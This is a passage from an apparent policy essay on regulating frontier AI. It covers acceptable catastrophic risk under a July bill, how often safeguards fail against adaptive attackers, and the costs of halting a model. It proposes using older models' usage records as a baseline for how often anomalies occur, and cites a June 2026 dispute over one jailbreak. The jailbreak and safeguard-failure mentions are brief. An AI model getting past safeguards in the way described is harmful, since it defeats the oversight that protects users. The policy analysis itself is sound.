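- How much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The July FRONTIER bill defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but set no maximum probability.
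- How often a safeguard will fail against attackers who keep changing their methods.
- How much harm a halt does, including to people who lose access to the AI model's help.

The acceptable level of risk is a political choice, and more testing won't settle it. The July bill required an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is sensible, but two honest assessors could differ by a factor of 1,000 on the probability of a catastrophe and reach opposite decisions.

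The frequency of anomalies in sound AI models is the easiest of these figures to improve. Developers could search the long usage records of their older models for the same odd behaviors and publish how often each appeared without leading to harm. This would give only a rough baseline, because no older model is certain to be sound and a new one may behave differently. It would still have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about how unusual one jailbreak was.
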